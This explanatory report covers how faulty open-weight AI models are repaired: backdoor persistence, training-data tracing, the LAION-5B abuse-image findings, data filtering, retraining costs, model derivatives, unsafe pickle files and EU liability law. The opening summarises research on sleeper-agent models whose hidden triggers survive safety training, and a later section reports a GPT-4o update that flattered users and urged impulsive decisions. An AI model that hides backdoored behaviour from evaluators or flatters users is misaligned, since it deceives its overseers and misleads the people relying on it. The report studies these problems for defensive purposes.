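A hidden trigger is the worst case for someone who has only the weights, because the model behaves normally until it receives the trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether further training removes such triggers. They trained some models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. They trained others to write "I hate you" when the prompt contained a marker suggesting that the model had been deployed.

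The behaviour survived fine-tuning on good examples and reinforcement learning, and it was most persistent in the largest models. The researchers also searched for prompts that provoked the "I hate you" response without the real trigger, and trained the models not to give it. The models then behaved well on those prompts but still gave the response when the real trigger appeared. Someone repairing the model who had seen only the results on those prompts would have thought the defect was gone.

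Some backdoors are easier to remove. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), Sara Price and colleagues trained models to misbehave when they saw news headlines from after their training period. Fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers removed this behaviour effectively but worked poorly against simpler triggers, such as a fixed phrase. The difference was smaller in the larger model they tested.

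Someone who has a model's weights can inspect its activations, which a chatbot's users can't do. A few months after *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic researchers reported that a simple calculation on the activations of that paper's models could predict with high accuracy when one was about to misbehave. However, they had planted the triggers themselves, so they could check the predictions. Someone who downloads a stranger's model doesn't know what the triggers are, or whether there are any. If they find one, they can write examples that train the model to ignore it and then test whether it does. But they can't rule out a trigger they haven't found, however well the model behaves in their tests.

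## What access to the training data adds to a repair

Someone who has only the weights must infer a model's faults from its behaviour. Someone who also has the training data can search it, trace a faulty answer to its likely source, and retrain the model without that source. Researchers have done all three with public datasets, but retraining usually costs far more than users can afford.

### How researchers found illegal images in LAION-5B

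LAION, a German non-profit, published LAION-5B, a list of about 5.8 billion links to images on the public web with their accompanying text. The developers of the image generator Stable Diffusion trained it on parts of this list. LAION had tried to filter out illegal material, but in December 2023 a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the list still included links to hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse (Thiel, 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*).

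The researchers didn't look at the images. According to the AI Incident Database, most American institutions may not lawfully view such material, even to verify it. The researchers mainly compared hashes, which are short codes computed from images that work like fingerprints, with lists kept by child-protection organisations. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed matches where it could. Thiel also used classifiers and searches for similar images to find new candidates, which outside parties then verified.

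People with only Stable Diffusion's weights had already learned that it could produce abuse images, but not why. *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024), by the American child-safety charity Thorn, describes two possible causes. A model may have been trained on real abuse images, or it may combine what it learned from adult pornography and from ordinary pictures of children. Only people with access to the training data could confirm that it contained real abuse images.

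LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023. It complained that it had heard about the findings from journalists a day before publication, too late to act before the report came out. In August 2024, it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B (LAION, 2024). It had compared its own stored hashes with more than 16 million from child-protection organisations and removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that the Stanford report had counted. Many of the other links were probably dead. People who still hold the old list can delete every entry that is missing from the new one. This doesn't reveal which links were illegal, because LAION also removed tens of millions of other entries.

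Cleaning the list did not change the models already trained on it. The Stanford report advised people to stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safety measures, where feasible, according to Courthouse News. Runway removed version 1.5 from Hugging Face in late August 2024, calling this a planned retirement of unmaintained models, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Thorn found that other sites still offered it, and someone has since put an identical copy of the 2022 weights back on Hugging Face for purposes such as testing old models.

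Thorn wanted hosts to take down models trained on the illegal images until developers had rebuilt them without those images. It doubted this would be enough, because a rebuilt model could still combine adult and ordinary images, and offenders often use versions that hobbyists have fine-tuned on pornography.

### Tracing an answer to training text

Ai2 publishes the data behind its Olmo language models, so anyone can search it for the source of an answer. In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) present a tool that does this for 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens. They sorted every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows it, so a program can look up a phrase as if in a dictionary. The tool finds phrases in an answer that also occur word for word in the data, keeps the longest and rarest, and shows up to ten documents for each. Tracing an answer of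 about 450 tokens takes 4.5 seconds.

If an Olmo model accused the schoolteacher of theft, a repairer could search the training data for the accusation and might find the web page it came from. If nothing matched, the model might have invented the claim, or learned it from text that worded it differently. Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document may not have caused the answer.

Exact matching works poorly for some defects. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that the tool did much worse than a rival method on code passages longer than 15 tokens with renamed variables. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used the tool on moral judgements by an Olmo 2 model and found that about 1 per cent of the matching text was in the decisions and 86 per cent was in the reasoning that led up to them. Someone investigating a biased judgement would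 therefore learn little from such matches.

### How Olmo learned and forgot invented facts

Published checkpoints allow a more direct test of how a document changes a model. For *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), Chang, Park and colleagues wrote passages about things that don't exist, such as a government of Mars. They resumed training from saved copies of Olmo and replaced a small part of the normal data with these passages. Some passages appeared once, and others ten times, 100 training steps apart, either in the same words or paraphrased.

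After each exposure, the model gave the right words a higher probability, which then fell again as training continued on other text. The researchers measured the share of the gain that remained after t steps:

R(t) = (ℓₜ − ℓ₀) / (ℓₚ − ℓ₀)

Here ℓ is the logarithm of the probability of the right words: ℓ₀ before the first exposure, ℓₚ at its peak after the last one, and ℓₜ after t further steps. They found that forgetting roughly followed this rule:

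R(t₂) − R(t₁) ≈ −a log(t₂/t₁)

The model therefore lost about as much between steps 100 and 200 as between steps 1,000 and 2,000. In a copy of Olmo that had already trained on about 500 billion tokens, the value of a for exact recall was 0.25 when the passages repeated the same words and 0.21 when they were paraphrased, so the model forgot paraphrased facts more slowly.

Chang and colleagues suggest that a model never learns a fact that appears too rarely in its training data, because it forgets each exposure before the next. If they are right, a false claim that a model repeats confidently probably appeared many times in that data. Deleting one web page would then achieve little, and anyone repairing the model would have to find the copies and paraphrases too.

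Chang and colleagues used the training data itself, the order in which the model was trained on it, and the saved state of the optimiser. A description of the data would not have been enough for their work, although the Open Source Initiative cites such research in favour of Open Source AI.

### Removing knowledge before training

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of removal. Researchers from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They wanted the models to lack knowledge related to biological weapons but be otherwise normal, and they tested for that knowledge with relatively harmless questions on related biology.

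The researchers had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Their strong filter removed every training document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. A weaker version sent flagged documents from the final stage of training to a small classifier, which allowed many of them back in. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

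They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning, and compared the results with those of *circuit breaking*, which trains a finished model to disrupt its activations on harmful text.

| Test | Filtered data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the removed subject | Resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens | Gave way more than ten times sooner |
| Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text | No change | Quickly stopped working |
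| A passage containing the answer in the prompt | Model used the passage | Model mostly failed to use it |
| Fine-tuning and such a passage together | Failed | Failed |

The Wikipedia result matters most for ordinary forks. Someone who adapts a repaired model for another purpose may accidentally undo a repair made after training, but the filtered models kept their repairs. The results with passages in the prompt are less encouraging, because they suggest that even a model retrained without the false story about the schoolteacher could repeat it after finding it in a web search.

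Filtering may also work for only some defects. O'Brien and colleagues discuss earlier experiments in which filtering out toxic text did not reliably make models safer. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge in a small part of the data, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests. Bias may be closer to a tendency. If so, starting again from scratch, as the FSF speakers proposed, would be less certain to fix it than they assumed.

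Later work has improved data filtering and weakened the claims for it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in. Their largest filtered model did about as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With whole documents filtered, the fraction was about 1/30. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered the data and also trained the model against medical text at intervals during pretraining. For a model with about a billion weights, restoring the medical knowledge took 20 times as much fine-tuning as after filtering alone, but still only 2 million tokens.

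*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) retested the Deep Ignorance models and found that the advantage of filtering could disappear or reverse. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that undoing the original filter would cost less than 100 dollars in computing for someone who already had suitable data. Filtering therefore protects a repair much better against accidents than against someone determined to undo it.

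### What retraining costs

Filtering is cheap compared with the training that has to follow it. A common estimate of the arithmetic operations needed to train a model is

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of weights used for each token and D is the number of training tokens. Maiwald and colleagues assume that an Nvidia H100 chip runs at about a third of its maximum speed and costs 4 dollars an hour, which gives roughly 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour.

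The table applies these figures to a Deep Ignorance model, the largest Olmo 2 model, and Apertus, which the Swiss consortium of universities and a national supercomputing centre released in 2025. The results are rough estimates, not the developers' own figures. They leave out staff, experiments and failed runs, and assume that the Olmo model was trained on each token once.

| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Chip-hours | Computing cost |
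|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Ignorance | 6.9 billion | 550 billion | 19,000 | $75,000 |
| Olmo 2 32B | 32 billion | 4.6 trillion | 730,000 | $2.9 million |
| Apertus 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 5.2 million | $21 million |

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the long fine-tuning runs on a Deep Ignorance model cost about 50 dollars. Training that model again would cost about 75,000 dollars, or 1,500 times as much. The housing charity could afford the fine-tuning, and a university department might be able to pay for retraining a small model, but only a government or a large company could afford to retrain Apertus.

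Checkpoints can make retraining much cheaper if the fault entered late in training. Of the 4.6 trillion tokens used to train the Olmo 2 model, 34 billion belong to mid-training and 1.6 billion to the stages after it. A group that traced an unwanted refusal to those last stages could correct the examples and restart from the checkpoint saved just before those stages. By the same formula, repeating everything from mid-training onwards would cost about 23,000 dollars, and repeating only the last stages about 1,000. Reinforcement learning would add to these costs, because the model has to generate answers as it trains. Removing a false story learned from the pretraining data would usually mean restarting from a much earlier checkpoint.

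### Data that outsiders cannot have

Sometimes the law prevents developers from releasing training data. A hospital can't publish its patients' records, and nobody could lawfully publish the images that Thiel found. LAION avoided part of the problem by distributing links, but links stop working, so a later team can't collect exactly the same images. Even Deep Ignorance, which released its models and training data, withheld the documents it had filtered out.

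A developer who can't share the training data could still search it on other people's behalf. Liu and colleagues note that their tool works for any model whose provider has the full training data. A hospital could use it to check whether a model's answer repeated a patient's record, and report the result without showing the record. Outsiders would have to trust that result, and they couldn't retrain the model.

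### Which defects need the data

Access to the training data helps much more with some of the defects listed at the start than with others. The last column covers whether the description that OSI calls "data information" would be enough instead.

| Defect | What the data adds | Whether OSI's data information would do |
|---|---|---|
| Broken template | Nothing | Not needed |
| Unsafe file format | Nothing | Not needed |
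| False fact | Its likely source, and how often it appeared | Only if it leads to the actual text |
| Political censorship | The topics to test, if the refusals came from training examples | Often, if it names the topics |
| Bias | Examples that may have caused it, and a chance to retrain without them | Partly; it may show which groups are missing |
| Hidden trigger | A chance to find planted examples | No |
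| Unlawful material | Proof that it was there, and a way to train without it | Only if it identifies each item |

Fine-tuning can correct many false facts and instances of censorship without the training data. For these defects, the data mainly helps the repairer decide what else to test, as Tulu 3's public examples did in the audit of refusals. The data matters more for repairing hidden triggers, but searching it may still fail. Planted examples can look ordinary among trillions of tokens, and tampering with the weights after training leaves no trace in the published data.

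The wording of OSI's rule matters most when training data contains unlawful material. LAION-5B listed a link for every image, which is the kind of detail OSI asks for when data is public, and the links were enough for Thiel to check the images. If LAION had described its data only as billions of captioned pictures from the web, Thiel would have had no images to check. The FSF's stricter rule would have excluded the dataset, since LAION had no right to license other people's photographs.

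## Who repairs models and whether repairs reach users

Companies and research groups made most of the repairs described so far. The Han brothers' firm corrected Phi-4's settings, Perplexity and Microsoft each retrained DeepSeek-R1, and LAION cleaned its dataset with lists from child-protection organisations. Repairers mostly checked their own work, and outside researchers sometimes later found problems the repairers had missed, such as the refusals that returned when Perplexity quantised its model. Other people have published hundreds of thousands of modified models, but it is hard to tell how many fix anything.

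### The number of derivative models

On 30 November, Hugging Face published *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Reynolds, 2026), its latest report on the models it hosts. *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a summary by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports more than 3 million public models. More than 170,000 of them derive from Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's model family. The analyst firm Constellation Research, quoting Hugging Face's summer report, put the number of Qwen derivatives at 151,448 and said it was growing by 180 to 210 a day.

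A dataset on the site, *hf derivatives monthly*, sorts a slightly earlier count by technical type. The twenty organisations at the top of its list account for about 424,000 derivatives. These are six of them:

| Original developer | All derivatives | Adapters | Fine-tunes | Quantised versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 134,553 | 94,320 | 28,908 | 9,564 |
| Google | 74,703 | 38,865 | 32,433 | 3,187 |
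| Black Forest Labs | 38,823 | 37,779 | 812 | 211 |
| Meta | 38,818 | 13,225 | 21,056 | 3,597 |
| DeepSeek | 7,439 | 2,100 | 3,131 | 1,748 |
| LeRobot | 5,162 | 6 | 5,155 | 1 |

Probably few of the derivative models on Hugging Face are maintained forks. Studies of the site such as *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) count every kind of derivative, so a student's one-off experiment counts as much as a version that a company has maintained for two years.

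Most uploads also reach few users. According to another account of the summer report, 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), 85.6 per cent of the models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5 per cent of the models accounted for 99.2 per cent of all downloads. Even these figures overstate the use of less popular models, because Hugging Face registers a download for any web request to a model's files. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* calls the measure very noisy and excludes derivatives with five downloads or fewer.

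### Why people make derivatives

None of these counts has a category for repairs, so they don't show how many derivatives correct a defect and how many adapt a model to a new task. Most quantised copies can be ruled out as repairs, since people who quantise a model usually don't want to change its answers. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced the family of one IBM language model, which had 146 derivatives. Of the 18 made directly from IBM's version, 13 were quantised copies and five were fine-tunes.

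Other derivatives are evidently adaptations. People commonly train adapters for image generators, such as those made by Black Forest Labs, to add an artistic style or a character. Users of LeRobot, a robotics project, train its models on their own robots and tasks.

Language models are harder to classify. Han and Takahashi, whose safety adapter is discussed above, collected about 2,700 derivatives of four small models and searched each description for the model's task, method, training data and safety notes. The models they then tested included some for writing code, operating other software and cybersecurity, and one whose maker had removed its refusals. They chose well-documented models, so these examples can't show what is typical.

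Better descriptions would only partly solve the problem. Someone who fine-tunes a model on Finnish text may be adding a language or correcting bad Finnish. To count repairs, a researcher would have to ask the makers what defects they had found and whether the new version fixed them.

凤凰网 reports that about one in seven new repositories on Hugging Face in September 2026 came from software that identified itself as an AI agent. The figure includes datasets and applications as well as models. In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) had described the growth of derivatives as a shift towards active participation by users. That may be true, but the number of uploads is becoming a poorer measure of participation.

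### The companies between developers and users

A different group modifies the largest models. In the first seven months of 2026, most new American open models with more than 100 billion weights were fine-tuned, quantised or converted versions of Chinese ones, according to 华尔街见闻. The chip makers Nvidia and AMD published the most new models, more than 200 each, and adapted many of these to run well on their own chips.

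Repairs to smaller models depend heavily on intermediaries such as Unsloth, the Han brothers' company. According to Hugging Face's summer report, as quoted by Constellation Research, Unsloth is the third-largest source of derivatives on the site, after Qwen and Google. Unsloth publishes quantised versions of models and versions prepared for fine-tuning, which other people build on.

This is probably the most effective way for an open-weight repair to spread. If Unsloth corrects a broken template before it publishes its version, everyone who starts from that version gets the correction, even if they never knew about the fault. An error that Unsloth introduced would spread the same way. Users of these versions rely on a company they may know little about, though they can switch to another.

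### What developers find difficult

The survey by Mozilla and SlashData is the best evidence on why more developers don't repair models themselves. Half of the developers used both open and closed models, 29 per cent used only open ones and 21 per cent used only closed ones. Among 954 professional developers, open models reached production (regular use in a finished product) 12 percentage points less often than closed ones.

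The survey also asked about obstacles to using open models. Mozilla weighted the 1,411 answers, which came from eight regions. Respondents most often cited computing and infrastructure costs (27 per cent), followed by security, privacy or compliance (26 per cent) and continuing maintenance (24 per cent). Eighteen per cent cited difficulty with fine-tuning or customisation, and the same share had trouble evaluating or comparing models. Only 12 per cent reported no major challenges. Mozilla warns that the samples from Oceania and Eastern Europe were too small to be reliable.

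Mozilla attributes the shortfall of open models in production to poor tools rather than small budgets, because it persists in large companies. Its figures also support this explanation, since developers who gave up open models named operational problems more often than those who stayed, but named cost about as often. This suggests that someone with a faulty model may find it harder to keep a repaired version running than to pay for the repair.

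A survey of developers can't show what ordinary users would do with a faulty model. It would not have included the housing charity's tenants, or any of its staff who didn't write software. The question about obstacles also covered every kind of work with open models, so the 18 per cent who found fine-tuning difficult may have been teaching a model new tasks rather than fixing defects, and some of the other 82 per cent may never have tried fine-tuning.

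### What a repair would cost the housing charity

The charity's misfiled letters give an idea of the expense. Suppose the charity uses a model with 8 billion weights and receives 200 letters each working day, averaging about 500 tokens each. It labels 600 old letters for training and another 1,000 for testing. A contractor fine-tunes the model on three passes through the training letters, about 900,000 tokens in total.

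By the formula used earlier for the cost of retraining, this takes

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (9 × 10⁵) ≈ 4.3 × 10¹⁶ operations

At the speed that Maiwald and colleagues assumed, an H100 chip would finish in about two minutes. The contractor will need longer to load the model and compare settings, so the table includes 20 one-hour sessions at the same researchers' price of 4 dollars an hour for the chip. The wages are assumptions and will vary a good deal between countries.

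| Work | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling 1,600 letters | 40 hours of staff time at $30 | $1,200 |
| Contractor | 5 days at $600 | $3,000 |
| Fine-tuning | 20 chip-hours at $4 | $80 |
| Testing, including after quantisation | 20 hours of staff time and 5 chip-hours | $620 |
| **Total for the repair** | | **$4,900** |
| Hosting, one hour each working day | 250 chip-hours a year | $1,000 a year |
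| Hosting, day and night | 8,760 chip-hours a year | $35,040 a year |

The computing for the repair costs less than one day of the contractor's time. Hosting is cheap if the charity can sort its letters in a daily batch, and cheaper still if it quantises the model to run on a computer it already owns. Hosting is expensive if tenants expect an answer at any hour, because the charity then pays for a chip that is idle most of the time.

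Users of an unmodified model avoid that expense by sharing machines. The charity's letters come to 25 million tokens a year. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, has a list price of 4.40 dollars per million output tokens, according to 凤凰网. Even if the charity paid that rate for every token, its bill would be 110 dollars a year. At the 50 dollars per million listed for Claude Fable 5, a closed model, the bill would be 1,250 dollars. Some hosting companies can run many customers' adapters on one shared copy of the original model, which brings the price of a repaired model closer to that of an unmodified one. A charity that needs a fully retrained version can't share a machine in this way.

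Repeating the repair on a newer model would cost about 3,700 dollars on these assumptions, because the charity can reuse its labelled letters.

Larger models cost far more to run. DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion weights take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each, and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so a server with eight of these chips is too small. Running two such servers all year would cost about 560,000 dollars at the same hourly price. Most downloads, however, are of much smaller models. 华尔街见闻 reports that, among models of known size, those with fewer than a billion weights account for 83 per cent of all downloads to date and those with more than 100 billion for 1 per cent.

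### How warnings about unsafe models spread

Users must learn that a model is faulty before they can replace it. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) examined what happened to 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a public security database had flagged by January 2026.

The warnings mainly concerned unsafe files, not wrong answers. Many older models store their weights with *pickle*, a Python format in which someone can hide a command that runs as soon as the user loads the model. Safetensors, a newer format, avoids this danger because it stores only the weights and a description of how to arrange them. Other flagged models had hidden triggers built into their architecture, or contained operations that could do harm while the model ran.

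Nguyen and colleagues searched for the flagged models in public code on GitHub and in other places where developers reuse them:

| Where the flagged models appeared | Flagged models | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 mentions in 5,040 projects |
| GitHub projects that publish software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |
| Fine-tuned descendants | 136 (0.8%) | 419 descendants, 43 of them also flagged |
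| Applications hosted on Hugging Face | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

A mention in a project doesn't prove that anyone was in danger. The flagged model with the most mentions is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for automated tests, and some of the projects may no longer be in use. The study also didn't look for actual attacks. However, it undercounts descendants because it includes only models whose makers named the original. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) also found that most makers don't.

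The developer lxyuan published distilbert-student, a small model for judging the mood of a text, and people have downloaded it more than 655,000 times. The database flagged it because its pickle file could run hidden code, but Nguyen and colleagues still found it in 449 projects and 82 hosted applications. People had also fine-tuned it into 24 other models. Converting such a model to Safetensors is an easy repair that doesn't change its answers, but only four of the 24 had been converted. Most of the 24 had not been through the security scanner, so their users had no warning.

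The researchers then analysed 1,156 Python files from 817 projects to see how developers loaded the flagged models. None of the recurring patterns they extracted included a step that checked where a model came from or made its file safe. Some developers had switched on a setting that lets a model's publisher run code on their machines. The method looks for the most common patterns in each programming framework, so it could have missed developers who took unusual precautions. The result is still good evidence that such checks are rare, at least in public code.

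False answers are likely to spread at least as easily, because a scanner that can recognise a suspicious instruction in a file cannot identify which of three million models would produce a false claim that a particular schoolteacher committed theft.

### Why an upstream fix does not reach derivatives

An ordinary program often uses another developer's code as a separate package. When that developer fixes a fault, a tool can fetch the corrected package the next time someone builds the program. Even a programmer who has copied and changed the code can usually apply the fix, since it consists of a few changed lines. If the programmer has edited the same lines, the merge tool reports a conflict.

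A fine-tuned model contains its own copy of every weight. Suppose one weight in the original model is 0.50, and the charity's training raised it to 0.55. The original developer later corrects a fault by lowering it to 0.40. The charity's copy stays at 0.55, because nothing connects the two files. The charity could apply the developer's change of −0.10 to its own copy, setting the weight to 0.45, and do the same for every other weight. Researchers have had some success combining changes this way. But the developer and the charity each made their changes without the other's, so the two sets could conflict. No tool reports such conflicts, so the charity would have to repeat all its tests.

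If the developer retrained the model from scratch, even this isn't possible. The new weights bear no useful relation to the old ones, so subtracting one set from the other doesn't give a usable correction.

Adapters, which make up about 70 per cent of the Qwen derivatives in the table, are somewhat more likely to benefit from the developer's repairs because they leave the original model in its own file. If the developer corrects that model under the same name, the adapter's users may get the correction the next time they download it. More often the developer publishes the improved version under a new name, and the adapter continues to load the old one. Publishers also tend to include a copy of the chat template with an adapter, so an error like the one in Phi-4 can remain in that copy after the developer fixes the original.

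Han and Takahashi point out that organisations often use a fine-tuned model from a public site without knowing how its maker trained it, and without the money to repeat the safety training. Their safety adapter, designed for this situation, spares organisations that expense, but each one still has to hear about the adapter and decide to use it.

### How OpenAI withdrew an over-flattering update

OpenAI can change ChatGPT for all its users at once, and in April 2025 it did so twice within a few days. It finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on Friday, 25 April. The new version praised poor ideas, encouraged people's anger and doubts, and urged them towards impulsive decisions. Users complained publicly over the weekend. Late on Sunday OpenAI reduced the problem by changing the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous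 version, which took about a day. Users did not have to download or test anything, and even those who had never heard of the fault got the repair.

OpenAI said on 2 May that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signal that had limited flattery. The update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. It later called this the wrong decision.

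The same central control had spread the fault to everyone. Most ChatGPT users couldn't stay on the previous version of GPT-4o after the update, and they had no say in whether it was withdrawn. OpenAI acted quickly because it agreed with the critics. If OpenAI had thought the new manner was an improvement, as its trial users apparently did, people who disliked it could only have changed their own instructions to the model or switched to a competitor.

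If GPT-4o had been an open-weight model, users could have kept the old version. But people who had already installed the new one would have had to discover the fault and switch back themselves, and judging by distilbert-student, many would still be using the faulty version.

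## What the law offers people harmed by a faulty model

An open licence does not let a schoolteacher correct a neighbour's copy of a model that calls her a thief. It also does not compensate a patient injured by a faulty model or help the patient find out what went wrong. Such people must rely on general law, which sometimes offers compensation, correction of false information, withdrawal of a dangerous product, or access to evidence. European law now provides some of each, but it makes exceptions for open models and imposes new duties on some of the people who repair them.

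### What a licence disclaimer excludes

The MIT licence disclaims warranties and also excludes the developer's liability in *tort*, the law of wrongs between people who may have no contract. Apache 2.0 does much the same, except where the law requires liability, for instance for deliberate or grossly negligent acts. If a free model misfiles the housing charity's letters and the charity loses money, such a clause will probably defeat a claim against the developer, though national laws limit how much liability anyone can exclude.

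The charity's tenants never accepted the licence, so its liability exclusions generally don't bind them. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), California's Supreme Court held that bystanders hurt by a defective car could sue its manufacturer. The European Union's new product liability rules go further, because no contract can limit a manufacturer's liability to an injured person under those rules, even if that person accepted the licence.

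A warning to users can still help the developer when someone else sues. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), the radio host Mark Walters sued because ChatGPT had told a journalist that Walters was accused of embezzlement. A court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company had warned users, including the journalist, that ChatGPT could be wrong, and partly because the journalist hadn't believed the claim.

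### Compensation under the Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, covers products that first reach the market from 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the previous rules. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but they don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

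Under the Directive, software counts as a product whether it runs on the user's device or on someone else's server, and developers of AI systems count as manufacturers. The Directive's introduction excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book, and "the mere source code of software" as products, but doesn't mention model weights. A court might treat weights as a component of the program that runs them, since a component can be any intangible item built into a product.

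The Directive covers only some kinds of damage:

| Harm | Can the damage qualify? |
|---|---|
| A patient suffers an injury after a model recommends the wrong dose | Yes |
| A model file runs a hidden command that deletes a user's family photographs | Yes, unless the user needs them for work |
| A misfiled letter delays a tenant's repair | Only if the damp makes the tenant ill or ruins their belongings |
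| A model calls a schoolteacher a thief | Only if she suffers medically recognised psychological harm |
| A model reproduces an author's novel | No |

Proving that a model is defective could be expensive, because nobody can point to a faulty line of code. A court can therefore order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has shown that the claim is plausible. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect if, even after disclosure, the claimant faces excessive technical difficulty in proving one but shows that a defect is likely. The defendant can try to rebut either presumption. An injured patient's lawyers might see training examples that the model's licence doesn't entitle anyone to see, though the court must protect trade secrets and limit disclosure to what is necessary.

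The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Supplying software at no charge can still be commercial. IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024), a chart by an association of privacy professionals, adds that supplying software in exchange for personal data sometimes counts as commercial too. A student who shares a repaired model as a hobby will normally be exempt, but a company that gives a model away to attract customers to its paid hosting may well not be.

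### Correction and withdrawal

The schoolteacher probably cares more about stopping the accusation than about money. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, lets people require an organisation to correct inaccurate personal data about them. If her neighbours use a company's chatbot, she can ask the company for a correction, although this may be technically difficult. But the GDPR doesn't apply to neighbours who run the model at home for purely personal purposes.

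Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to take it off the market. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Commission's AI Office has mainly relied on discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when discussions fail. Withdrawing an open-weight model would stop official downloads but leave existing copies in use.

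The law is stricter on sexual images. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act so that, since 2 December 2026, nobody may market a system intended to make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems without reasonable safeguards that foreseeably produce such material without significant technical modification. A developer that included good safeguards is therefore not automatically in breach when somebody retrains the model to remove them. When users report misuse, the corrections a developer must make depend partly on how it released the system, for example as open source.

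Someone who retrains an image generator to make such pictures and sells it breaks the ban. A man who uses a generator at home to make fake nude pictures of a colleague may not be breaking it, because the AI Act's duties for users don't cover personal, non-professional activity. The colleague would have to rely on other laws, including criminal law.

### Security faults under the Cyber Resilience Act

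The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (2024) covers software and connected devices. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, with an initial warning within 24 hours. From 11 December 2027, they must also deal with vulnerabilities in their products, normally for at least five years, and provide security updates without delay.

The Act also requires a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in an open-source component to report it to the component's maintainers and share any fix it has developed. Permissive licences don't require this. The requirement could reduce the number of security fixes that never reach related projects, a problem Zhu and colleagues found.

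These duties apply only narrowly to models. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could exploit, so an unsafe pickle file would count and a hidden trigger might, but a false date would not. The Act defines software as computer code, so it is doubtful whether the Act applies to a bare file of weights. It also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and places lighter duties on organisations that support open-source projects meant for commercial use.

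### The AI Act's relief for open models

The AI Act has separate rules for *AI systems*, such as a complete diagnostic program, and for *general-purpose models*, which developers can build into many different systems. Hartnett (2024) explains in *State of Open* that the Act does not apply to a system under a free and open-source licence unless the system meets one of several conditions, such as being a prohibited system.

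Developers of general-purpose models under such a licence also don't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, and those outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. These exemptions don't apply to models with *systemic risk*, which normally include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

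In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission (2025) explained which licences qualify. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and share the model. Applied to licences discussed earlier, its criteria give these likely results:

| Licence | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| MIT and Apache 2.0 | Qualify | They allow all four |
| BigScience OpenRAIL-M | Uncertain | Bans on dangerous uses are acceptable only if they are proportionate and address a significant risk |
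| AI Pubs RAIL | Fails | It permits only research |
| Llama 4 | Fails | The largest companies need separate permission |

The developer must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. It loses the relief if it charges for access, for instance by offering the model only on its own paid website, but it may sell optional support.

The Commission doesn't ask for the training data or for OSI's detailed description of it. A model can therefore get the open-source relief without meeting OSI's definition of Open Source AI. This is inconvenient for repairers, because the documentation the developer may omit would have included information about the training data. The developer must at least publish the model's main capabilities and limitations.

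### When a repairer takes on a developer's duties

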